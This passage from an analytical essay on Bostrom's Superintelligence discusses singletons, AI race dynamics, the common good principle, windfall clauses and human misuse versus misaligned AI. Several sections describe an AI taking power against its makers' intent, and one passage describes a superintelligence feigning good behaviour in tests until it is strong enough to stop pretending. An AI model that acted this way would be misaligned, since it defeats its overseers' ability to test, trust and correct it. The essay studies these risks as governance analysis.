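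Caplan and Bostrom agree about much of this, and Bostrom had written that a bad singleton might last forever. They disagree about which danger is larger. Caplan's 5% cannot settle that, because he was not estimating what would happen after one project had gained a decisive strategic advantage. That project could already take over, and the question would be whether it should hold back and leave the world to its rivals.

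Caplan's examples are still useful because in both, the rulers softened after a dictator died. A regime with superintelligence might not lose its leader this way, since Bostrom writes on page 245 that a superintelligence could almost certainly find ways to keep people alive and healthy indefinitely. Shulman's loyal copies would remove another source of change, because the police would have the same views under the tenth ruler as under the first. A democratic singleton could also use these tools to last, so the character of the first government would matter far more than it has in past revolutions.

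### The wise-singleton threshold

In chapter 6 Bostrom explains why a singleton might not need anything like superintelligence to shape the very long-term future. He defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" (p. 100). A set of abilities is above the threshold if a patient system that had them, understood the risks that could destroy it, and faced no intelligent opponents could eventually settle and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe.

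Bostrom's diagram on page 101 shows how this might go. A species with too few members or too little technology tends to die out quickly. With a little more, its fate depends on luck. A wise singleton above the threshold almost certainly keeps gaining abilities until it has nearly everything that physics allows. In the long run, a wise singleton either goes extinct or gains enormous power.

Bostrom thinks humanity passed this threshold some time ago. Grace writes in *Superintelligence 8* that our own intelligence is sufficient. A wise singleton with only today's technology could postpone dangerous inventions and first improve its education, its information technology and its ways of making decisions together. The delay would add little risk from natural dangers such as asteroid strikes, which are very unlikely over the periods involved. Bostrom writes on page 103 that humanity is neither a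 singleton nor wise in this sense.

A group that had just taken power would need to keep its lead only until it had removed its rivals. After that, Bostrom argues on page 99, the absolute level of its abilities would hardly matter, since it could develop whatever it lacked without competition. It could then send out self-copying probes that checked their own instructions for errors, so that the founders' values spread unchanged from star to star. Bostrom estimates that the resources within reach could support at least 10^58 human lives, simulated on computers. A few people's preferences might determine how all of those lives went.

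Bostrom defines "wise" as patient and careful about risks to survival, so a cruel or unjust government could qualify as easily as a good one. A reckless government might destroy itself before its cruelty or kindness had much effect.

The threshold also has a condition that human rulers might find hard to meet. A singleton is by definition well coordinated internally and has no outside opponents, so the threshold describes how far a stable ruler could go but does not explain why a ruler would be stable. An AI that is a single agent might easily be stable. A human group would need loyal enforcement, good surveillance and some way of settling who is in charge. If its members kept expelling one another, as the hundred conspirators might, it would not meet Bostrom's definition however powerful its machines were.

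## The common good principle

Bostrom's main safeguard against rule by a few people is a moral norm he calls the common good principle (end of chapter 14, p. 254). Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence only to benefit humanity as a whole, and it should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". He hoped that researchers and organisations would voluntarily commit to it long before anybody could build such a system.

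In an endnote on page 303, Bostrom explains what he means by the principle. Animals and digital minds that can feel should also count. A developer may not substitute their own moral views for those of the wider community. The principle allows private ownership of superintelligent systems and does not favour any particular legal or political order. But the people who choose that order should do so for everyone's benefit, not just that of "whoever happened to be the first to develop superintelligence".

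### Why racing teams cut safety

Bostrom begins his case for the principle on page 246 with the dangers of competition. A race dynamic exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the rival is imaginary. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed Germany might be close to having one.

Box 13 (pp. 247–248) describes a simple model of such a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the mathematics. Each of n teams has a capability, which represents its skill and luck and is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and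 a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, not even its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ on average. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

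se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take every precaution.

Having more teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Enmity between teams reduces safety because it makes beating a rival more valuable. A high μ increases safety because skill and luck then decide most races, so a team gains little by neglecting safety.

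Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 1, meaning capability and safety count equally.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
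| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities does harm because a team that learns it is weak can win only by taking more risk. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, and a narrow lead leaves little room for precautions.

Bostrom concludes in Box 13 that each increase in information makes the race worse, and that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario. The formulas support his claim that ignorance is safest, but Armstrong and colleagues note exceptions to the other two claims that he leaves out of the book. At half enmity, the teams in the table are safer if they know everybody's capability than if they know only their own. More teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ at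 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

Bostrom draws two practical lessons that hold fairly well despite these exceptions. Competing teams should merge where they can, and they should have a stake in each other's success, for example by investing in each other. In the table, halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about capability eliminates the risk.

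### How far to trust the race model

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought the model too simple to match real competition. His comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, the notes for the reading group's session on collaboration. He pointed out that safety and capability need not conflict. Customers might prefer careful companies, and an AI system that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful at all. This is a good reason to expect companies to make safety improvements that customers notice, but it is less reassuring about a rare catastrophe, which customers would not notice until it happened.

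Grace found Bostrom's description of the model unclear because he calls safety a "penalty". If precautions had only drawbacks, she wrote, nobody would take any, even without competitors. A team that takes no precautions may win the race but end up with a worthless world, so in many models competition reduces safety below the level people want without eliminating it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety falls to zero only if capability makes almost no difference.

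An experiment supports Bostrom's worry in Box 13 that a team will take more risks if it learns it is losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development, and the unsafe choice helped them catch up. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. It is hard to say how far these results apply to laboratories with billions of dollars at stake.

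Recent theory casts more doubt on his warning about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how quickly to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This is consistent with the result in *Racing to the Precipice* if the two differ because the teams in that paper choose once and cannot respond to one another. Secrecy may help competitors who have no hope of cooperating, but companies or countries that want to slow down together need to see whether the others have done so.

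*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* traces the pressure to race to three sources: developers discount the future, do not bear all the harm they might cause, and compete for a prize. Sharing the gains would mainly weaken the third. Bostrom notes in an endnote that a project which cares little about the distant future may skimp on safety even when it knows it has no competitor.

### Sharing the risk and the gain

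Bostrom makes a moral argument for sharing on page 250. A project that builds a superintelligence endangers everyone on the planet, including people who never agreed to it, so he argues that fairness requires at the very least that everyone get a share of the gain. This argument does not depend on any belief in equality.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, make the same argument about a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk, so she should receive a fair share of the benefits if things go well. They extend this into a "Risk Compensation Principle". When nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, for instance because they would be dead, policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself. They add that governments should not apply this so strictly that it discourages useful experiments,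 which also benefit outsiders.

The argument shows how a project should treat people if it goes ahead, but not that going ahead is permissible, because compensating people is different from getting their consent. The girl might prefer to keep her present life rather than gamble it for any prize.

### Why more sponsors should mean wider sharing

Bostrom admits that a small project run by an altruist could share its gains with everyone. On average, though, he expects projects with many sponsors to share more widely. Sponsors will presumably want at least a fair share, so a project with more sponsors will benefit more people. More outsiders will also have friends or relatives in the project, and a large group is more likely to include someone who wants to benefit everybody.

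Generosity also costs a project's members less as the project grows. If 90% of people belonged to a project and shared its wealth equally, raising everyone else to the same level would cost the members 10% of their holdings. If only 1% belonged, it would cost them 99%.

A broad project is also more likely to operate under public oversight, which might keep "a clique of programmers or private investors" from taking everything. But in an endnote Bostrom warns that oversight by one government might let one nation keep all the gains. He thinks this would be worse than a project run by altruists who answer to nobody but make sure everyone benefits. Even the citizens of the winning country might get nothing if a political elite or a few officials kept the gains.

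A project's sponsors can have very different amounts of influence over it. Anthropic's public shareholders, for example, will pay for much of the company's work but have a minority of the votes. They can expect a share of its profits but cannot make the company share profits with anyone else. Bostrom's argument works best for a project whose many sponsors can direct it.

### One galaxy or a billion

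Bostrom also argues that sharing is usually in people's own interest. Rivals have less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence if everyone will benefit equally, and a project that can prove it is altruistic should attract more supporters and fewer enemies.

Bostrom claims that most people would prefer one sure galaxy to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies (p. 250), which fits the square-root rule for a limited appetite. Under that rule, the sure galaxy has a value of √1 = 1. The square root of a billion is about 31,600, so the gamble has a value of 31,600 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or about 0.00003. Both give one galaxy on average, but the sure galaxy is worth more than thirty thousand times as much.

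Bostrom adds in an endnote that people would make the same choice about much smaller prizes. Most would rather have a billionth of the Earth's resources than a one-in-a-billion chance of owning the whole planet.

Utilitarians are an exception because they want as much total happiness as possible, and a billion galaxies could support a billion times as many happy lives as one. They would value the galaxy and the ticket equally, and would take the ticket if the odds were even slightly better. People who care mainly about their rank are another exception.

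Digital minds that want extremely long lives are a less clear exception. Bostrom points out that such a life needs calculations done one after another, and physics limits how many of those a computer can do. Beyond some point, extra galaxies would not make the life longer.

The lottery fits somebody with almost no chance of winning, but a leading project has much better odds. Under the square-root rule, a group with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a billion galaxies should value that chance at about 316, compared with 1 for a guaranteed galaxy. It should agree to share only if its chance of winning were below about one in 31,600. A group with a strong chance would share only if its wants were much easier to satisfy than this rule assumes. If one galaxy gave its members 90% of everything they could want, they would gamble it for the rest only if they had at least a 90% chance of winning.

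So self-interest gives nearly everybody a reason to support sharing, but it may not persuade the few people whose agreement matters most. Bostrom proposes getting their agreement before anybody knows who those people will be.

### Windfall clauses and the case for starting early

On page 253 Bostrom compares the early years of AI to a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. As long as nobody knows which project will finish first, each has a reason to agree to share. As the finish gets closer, the leading project has more to lose by agreeing.

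Bostrom thought a formal worldwide project would be premature because few people took superintelligence seriously yet. He also thought it might speed up AI research, which could be dangerous before anyone had solved the control problem. A moral norm would avoid both drawbacks, and it could begin as a voluntary commitment by people and organisations working on AI, gain wider support, and eventually become law or part of a treaty.

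Companies could still make money under the principle. On page 254 Bostrom proposes that a firm adopt a "windfall clause", a promise to share any profits above a very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. With that limit, a company that made $3 trillion in profit in a year would keep $1 trillion for its shareholders and share the other $2 trillion, or about $250 for each of eight billion people.

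Bostrom thinks such a promise would cost a firm almost nothing, because no firm expects to earn that much. If a company saw a one in 100,000 chance of ever earning $1 trillion above the limit, the promise would cost it $10 million on average. If that chance rose to one in a hundred, the promise would cost $10 billion, and managers would find it much harder to explain to investors.

States could make a similar agreement. If one state's economy exceeded, say, 90% of the world's, it would share the excess evenly with everybody. This is a weak limit on power, because a state with 90% of world output could probably do whatever it liked. In an endnote, Bostrom suggests that the threshold could depend on population, that the state could keep somewhat more than an equal share as an incentive, or that the agreement could cover influence over humanity's future instead of money. Only the last of these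 changes deals directly with who would rule.

### Who took up the idea

The principle soon spread beyond the book. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar in California. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants accepted. The last, titled "Common Good", followed Bostrom's wording closely and added that superintelligence should not serve just one state or organisation. Thousands of people signed the list, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director.

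OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that would unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to success first. This would reduce the number of competitors in Box 13. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

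To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to judge for itself that a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close to success, at the moment when it had the most to lose by standing aside. No leading developer is known to have stood aside for another in this way.

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) turned Bostrom's paragraph into a full proposal. It defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental AI breakthroughs that transform the economy. A firm would promise in advance to donate a significant part of it, whereas Bostrom would have the firm donate everything above the limit. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm caused by the AI that earned it. *The Windfall Clause* presents the idea as a starting point for debate and "not as a bullet-proof solution".

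*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way between other methods of sharing AI profits, such as taxation, which might not be enough if a few laboratories monopolised the gains. Besides fairness between countries and help for people who lose their jobs, it gives a reason that Bostrom did not, which is that generative AI earns money from centuries of human writing and art, so sharing the profits would partly repay the people whose work made it possible.

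*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause to the race model from *Racing to the Precipice* and finds that firms would often benefit from joining one. Its formula for a team's average payoff helps explain why. With five teams that know each other's capabilities and μ at 1, each can expect about 3% of the value of a successful project at full enmity. At half that enmity, each could expect about 20%, because the winner would take more care and the losers would get something out of its success. A real clause would be less attractive than this, since the winner would have to pay for it.

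### A guaranteed floor

In the 2018 version of their paper, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also make a less demanding case for sharing. They suppose the economy has grown so much that 5% of its output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. They calculate this would need a world economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take around two centuries, but they expect advanced AI to make growth much faster.

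In a world that rich, whether the wealthy gave anything would matter much more than how much they gave. An extremely rich state might be able to give everybody in the world a good life with 0.1% of its income. Giving 10% instead might make little difference, but giving nothing would be a disaster for everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues call the minimum they want "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

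This greatly reduces what the common good principle has to achieve. A selfish winner would have to give up almost nothing for everyone to live well, so even a little kindness would be enough. But this argument covers only what money can buy. They think people feel much the same way about power, and that most would prefer guaranteed control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. A winner that paid everybody a generous income but made all the decisions would not satisfy that preference.

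### OpenAI gives up its cap

For some years OpenAI had something close to a windfall clause. When it created a profit-making company in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Any profit beyond the limits would go to the non-profit organisation that controlled the company.

OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to further shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Sam Altman had said in May that the cap made sense when it looked as if one organisation might dominate the development of general AI, but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

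A simplified example shows what changed. Suppose the cap would have let all investors together receive $1 trillion.

| Value of the company | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus any further shares |

The Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, but worse in the extreme case that Bostrom's windfall clause was meant for. Altman's reason for the change depends on that case being unlikely. If Bostrom is right that one project could pull far ahead after a crossover, today's strong competition is poor evidence that no company will ever need a cap.

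OpenAI's decision also supports Bostrom's point about timing. The cap seemed to cost little in 2019, when OpenAI was a small laboratory. Six years later OpenAI needed enormous sums from investors, who had reason to think the limit might one day cost them money. An early promise helps only if its makers cannot easily withdraw it later. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had some power over the change because a charity was involved, and they let it go ahead on conditions. An ordinary company might not have needed anyone's permission to drop its own windfall clause.

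### Shares instead of a promise

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a different way of spreading the gains, in which one or more companies develop general AI and people around the world can buy their shares. The companies would improve their corporate governance and work under rules set by a government, possibly in partnership with it. Governments would reduce the risk of expropriation, and could add international agreements as far as these proved desirable and feasible.

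Bostrom calls the present situation "an imperfect and partial approximation" of this model. He does not claim to be highly confident in the model, and wants people to be able to compare it with other options. He intends it mainly for the period before and around the arrival of general AI, and it leaves open what should happen afterwards.

The model has the advantage of relying on familiar institutions. The October 2025 discussion *open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that property rights are well tested, whereas a newly designed world body would not be. Both individuals and foreign governments could buy shares. That could also weaken the race dynamic, because a country that owned part of another country's leading company would lose less if that company won. In the race model, that country's enmity would fall.

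However, the model would share the gains less evenly than the common good principle requires. In 2014 Bostrom wanted profits above the limit to go to all of humanity, whereas shares pay the people who can afford them. The girl in Azerbaijan would bear the same risk as a rich investor and probably own nothing, unless her government bought shares for her. Taxes or a windfall clause could spread the gains more evenly, and the model allows either.

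Ownership may not bring control either, as with Anthropic's public shares. Wide shareholding would limit the power of a few insiders only if the shares carried enough votes, which is presumably one reason Bostrom asks for stronger corporate governance.

### Whose ideals count?

"Widely shared ethical ideals" could mean ideals held by nearly everybody or by a bare majority. Few people object to health, safety or freedom from hunger, but many disagree about religion, punishment and the treatment of animals. The endnote on animals and digital minds goes further than some cultures would accept.

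Bostrom knew that the principle was vague. He thought a vague version could "serve well as a starting point", but that people would eventually have to turn it into specific, verifiable requirements. The vagueness helped the principle spread, since a company, a government and a philosopher could all sign it without agreeing on much, but it also makes violations hard to prove. A government that imposed its own ideology on the world could say that its ideals were widely shared, and the principle names nobody who could overrule it.

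Epsilon-magnanimity avoids some of these disputes. If resources are plentiful, many groups can have what they value without first agreeing on whose values are best. Bostrom and colleagues limit the idea to values that people oppose mainly because of the resources they would use. The idea does not help when one group wants to forbid what another wants to do.

Bostrom and his colleagues use the term "super-persuader" for an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Such a system would undermine any appeal to agreement, because its owners could create the widely shared ideals they were supposed to follow. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest counting a person's consent as valid only if that person had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approved the deal. This would help only if the adviser were independent of the persuader. Bostrom himself prefers that the machine work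 out what humanity would want on reflection, a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, but somebody would still have to build that goal into the machine.

### What would hold the winner to its promise?

A reader in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion accepted that everybody would support the common good principle before superintelligence existed, but thought a party that gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it, especially with competitors or enemies. The only hope the reader saw was an early collaboration so closely intertwined that no party could cheat.

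Ordinary law may not be enough to restrain AI projects. A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* argues that people who expect either utopia or extinction within five years will hardly fear prison, and doubts that inspectors could tell a dangerous project from a safe one. The argument about prison applies best to people who are sure their project is about to succeed. Before that point, a company needs investors, chips, electricity and staff, and a court or a government can cut off all of these.

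Once a project had a decisive strategic advantage, no court could compel it to honour a windfall clause. Bostrom's guarantee holds only "insofar as the commitments could be trusted" (p. 254). *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project might also give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be its own decision.

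The principle can therefore have most of its effect before any project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It may influence who joins a project and which orders they refuse, and it may lead rivals to take fewer risks if they believe one another's promises. On page 259 Bostrom writes that pious words will not make a dangerous technology safe, but he thinks people who repeat them may gradually come to mean them. The developers could also build the commitment into the system's goals while outsiders can still inspect those goals, but the developers would first have to solve the control problem.

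Another approach is to stop any single party from controlling the winning project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers a joint project between several countries to regulated private companies. A joint project would be more likely to become a monopoly, which would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with risks. But it would also be more centralised, which could lead to the abuse of power that the common good principle is meant to prevent.

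Forethought also compares its proposal with a project led by the United Nations. A smaller group of countries would be easier to assemble, make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and be less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. But it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, whose absence could bring back the race.

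## How the book separates human seizure of power from misaligned AI

The common good principle is a rule for people whose superintelligence does what they want. Most of *Superintelligence* is about machines that pursue goals their makers did not intend and take power for themselves. Bostrom knew that a few people might also use a well-behaved system to take over the world, but he discusses this in scattered passages. He may have regarded human misuse as a separate danger. Or he may have seen it as part of the control problem and the choice of a machine's goals, so that solving those two problems would also deal with misuse.

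### One failure with two causes

About ten years before the book, Bostrom discussed the two dangers together in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence should have philanthropy as its top goal, and that at least all humans, and probably many animals, should get a significant share of what it could provide. One risk he saw was that its makers would fail to give it this goal.

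The creators might fail on purpose, by building the system to serve only a "select group of humans". Or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals. Bostrom's example is a machine that only wants to make paperclips, and turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Elsewhere in the paper, he says the small group might be the system's "own creators or those who commissioned it", so he already had both engineers and sponsors in mind.

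*Superintelligence* gives some support both to separating human seizure of power from misaligned AI and to grouping them together. A selfish decision and an engineering mistake need different remedies, since more careful engineering would not stop creators who wanted to rule. But Bostrom counts them as the same failure because his test is whether the machine serves everyone. A machine that faithfully served a dictator would fail that test, as would one that only made paperclips.

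In the paper, Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence with a clear top goal would have no reason to change it, because it would judge any change by that goal. He finds this reassuring, since a machine that starts out friendly should stay friendly. He does not mention that a machine whose top goal was to serve one family would also keep that goal, and would never come to serve everyone else. He sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence that serves "some particular human" and has no wish to revolt.

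### The oracle's operator

Chapter 10 contains the clearest evidence that Bostrom saw misuse as a separate danger. The chapter compares several kinds of superintelligence. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues broad goals on its own. After several pages on how to keep an oracle truthful and confined, Bostrom writes on page 148 that misuse is a risk "even if the oracle itself works exactly as intended". An oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and this power "might be illegitimate and it might not be used for the common good".

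Although an oracle only answers questions, its advice could help its operator take over the world. Bostrom writes that it could give step-by-step instructions for doing whatever a genie could do, or even write the program for a genie. In an endnote he adds that an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could also supply the program. The operator would ask whether the program's first binary digit was a zero, then ask about each later digit in turn. A program of a million digits would take a million questions, which an ordinary computer could ask.

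On page 150, Bostrom compares the danger from the system itself with the danger from the people who use it (see table).

| Kind of system | How well its makers could contain it | Power it would give whoever controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Best, because they could keep it in a sealed "box" | Enormous |
| Genie | Less well, because it has to act in the world | Enormous |
| Sovereign | Not at all by boxing | Possibly none, if its makers gave nobody special influence over it |

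If losing control of the AI were the only danger, Bostrom would rank the oracle as safest and the sovereign as most dangerous. But a sovereign's makers could design it to favour no person or group and to resist any attempt to corrupt its goals. The sovereign might therefore offer the best protection against human rulers, even though it is the hardest to contain. Bostrom can identify this conflict because he treats misuse as a separate danger rather than as one way of losing control.

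Bostrom also considers an oracle or genie that accepts instructions only from a designated authority. In an endnote he objects that the authority might become corrupt or that someone might blackmail it. This restriction would limit who could misuse the machine but would not prevent misuse.

Bostrom warns about the power of an oracle's operator, then adds that using an oracle could also be extremely dangerous for the operator. He says similar worries arise for other kinds of superintelligence and refers the reader to chapter 13, on choosing a machine's goals, for a fuller discussion.

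### Sharing out the programmers' power

Bostrom begins chapter 13 by supposing that people have solved the control problem and can give a superintelligence any goal they like (p. 209). At first he worries mainly that they would choose badly by mistake. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Slavery was still legal in the American South 150 years before the book was published, and people today very likely hold some moral beliefs that are gravely mistaken. Fixing those beliefs in a superintelligence would make the mistakes permanent.

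His remedy, which he calls indirect normativity, is to describe the goal abstractly and let the machine work out the details. His main example is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The machine would act on what humanity would want if people were better informed, had thought harder, were closer to their own ideals, and had developed together.

The machine would estimate what people would want under these better conditions, and act only where it had some confidence in the estimate and people's improved wishes broadly agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to need less agreement to prevent a particular outcome than to steer everyone towards one. People's wishes about their own wishes would count too. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want to be rid of the craving, and the machine could take the second wish into account when weighing the first.

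Critics object that blending everybody's values would produce something nobody liked, like a mixture of everyone's favourite dishes. Bostrom replies that people who disagree about food can still agree that it should not be poisonous. The machine could prevent the harms that everyone rejects and let people decide the rest for themselves.

It also would not have to govern for ever. It would run once and then replace itself with whatever people's improved wishes favoured, perhaps a democratic world government or a set of equal property rights that it enforced in the background. If those wishes were for it to do nothing, it would shut itself down.

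Yudkowsky gave seven arguments for the proposal, and one of them concerns human power. Under the heading "Avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind" (p. 214), Bostrom describes a small group of programmers whose system grows into a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. The programmers would control humanity's entire future, which he calls "a hideous responsibility for any mortal to shoulder". They could not escape it, since even abandoning the project would have enormous consequences. But if they made the machine follow everybody's extrapolated wishes, they would in effect share their influence with all of humanity.

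This would give rivals less to fight over, as would a promise to share the gains. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who would both hate any compromise between their views. Each could still accept the proposal, because each believes that wiser and better-informed people would agree with them.

Nothing in the proposal makes the programmers use it. Bostrom admits that they would play a "starring causal role" in choosing to run it over something else. The hijacking passage is about conscientious people who find their power a burden, but a group that enjoyed its power would choose another goal.

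On pages 216 and 217, Bostrom writes that a selfish individual, group or nation might try to get a larger share of the future by excluding others from the "extrapolation base", the set of people whose wishes guide the machine. He calls this a power grab and answers three excuses for it.

One excuse for excluding others is that the sponsor paid for the machine and deserves to own the result. Bostrom thinks this is probably false, because the project endangered everyone and owes them compensation. Another is that many people have evil wishes, which would turn the future into a nightmare if the machine followed them. He takes this more seriously, since nobody knows how much good and bad there is in the average person. But he suspects that the people keenest to exclude others would have an unusual amount of bad in them.

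The remaining excuse for war is that a rival's machine will not work as promised, even if the rival honestly intends to serve everyone. Bostrom says projects that disagree about this should find a more reliable way than war to settle it.

These are good answers for somebody who is open to persuasion. A group that wanted to exclude others would also gain most by excluding nearly everyone. If the roughly seven billion people alive when Bostrom wrote had equal influence, excluding half of them would only double the share of each person who remained. Excluding everybody except a thousand insiders would multiply each insider's share by seven million.

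Bostrom discusses two design choices that might make a reluctant sponsor more willing to cooperate. The first is "incentive wrapping" (pp. 222–223), which means including rewards for the project's contributors in the machine's goals, for instance by giving their wishes extra weight. In an endnote he says that an ethical project should keep these rewards modest, and compares a project with excessive rewards to a charity that spends 90% of its income on bonuses for its fundraisers and on advertising. Such a reward might win over a sponsor who was only partly selfish, but the sponsor would probably decide how large it was.

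The second is how much of the future to show the sponsor in advance. Before starting a sovereign, a project could ask an oracle what the sovereign would do. Bostrom thinks this would be prudent on balance, because it could reveal a disastrous mistake in time to prevent it. But he notes that some people might worry that a sponsor who saw the sacrifices morality required would refuse to go ahead. He suggests giving the reviewer only a simple veto, which they could use a few times before the whole project ended. A reviewer who followed this rule couldn't adjust the future to their own taste.

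### The two agency problems

In his discussion of the control problem in chapter 9, Bostrom asks how a sponsor can ensure that a project produces a superintelligence "that would realize the sponsor's goals" (p. 127). He does not ask whether those goals are good. In each of his two agency problems, one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent.

In the first principal-agent problem, the engineers may act against the sponsor's interests, mainly while they are developing the system. Bostrom thinks ordinary management can deal with this. The sponsor can check the backgrounds of key staff, record every change to the software, and have several independent monitors and auditors watch the work. These safeguards cost money and discourage independent thought, so a project in a close race may use too few of them.

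In the second problem, the agent is the superintelligence itself, which may harm the project once it is running. This problem needs new techniques because a superintelligence could plan ahead and behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Engineers can usually test a new technology in a laboratory and introduce it gradually, but a superintelligence's good behaviour during tests would be very little evidence that it was safe.

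Bostrom summarises the two problems in an exhibit on page 128. One entry pairs the sponsor with the developer, and the other pairs the project with the system. No entry pairs the rest of humanity with the sponsor.

An endnote on page 282 illustrates the range of human ambition that the exhibit does cover. Bostrom imagines that most voters want their country to build a particular kind of superintelligence. They elect a candidate who promises it but might not keep her word. If she does, the officials she instructs may follow the letter of her orders and ignore their spirit, and the scientists they hire may have plans of their own. The director of one laboratory lies awake imagining that a technician, Dr. T. R. Eason, creeps into his office at night and changes the machine's goal from "serve humanity" to "serve Dr. T. R. Eason".

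Dr. Eason is trying to seize power, and the safeguards in chapter 9 might catch him. But he counts as a problem there because he disobeys the people he works for. If the sponsor had ordered a machine to serve only the sponsor, and Eason had secretly changed its goal to "serve humanity", he would have been just as disloyal, and the same safeguards would have been just as likely to catch him.

An agency problem requires a principal, and most of humanity never appointed the sponsor as its agent. Bostrom's voters did appoint their leader, so if she betrayed them it would be an agency problem of the first kind. He also allows the sponsor to be humanity as a whole, in which case anyone who diverted the machine for private ends would be an unfaithful agent. His scheme therefore covers human seizure of power when the sponsor is everyone, but a narrower sponsor leaves more people out. A single owner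 who wanted to rule the world would not be betraying any principal.

### How much space each danger gets

Chapters 7, 8, 9 and 12, which take up 64 pages, are almost entirely about the AI. Bostrom discusses what goals it might have, how those goals could lead to disaster, and how people might contain it or give it better goals.

The passages about people misusing a system that works are much shorter. They consist of a few sentences on page 148, a paragraph on page 150, two paragraphs on page 214 and about a page on pages 216 and 217. The argument for sharing the gains (pp. 249–254) and the discussion of whether a project would form a singleton (pp. 87–90) bring the total to about a dozen pages, though much of the singleton discussion is about AI systems that act for themselves.

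The index shows the same imbalance. It has entries for "paperclip AI", "perverse instantiation" (a machine achieving its stated goal in a way its makers would hate) and "mind crime" (harm to conscious beings that exist only inside a computer), but none for misuse, tyranny or dictatorship. This is weak evidence, since publishers often have someone other than the author compile the index.

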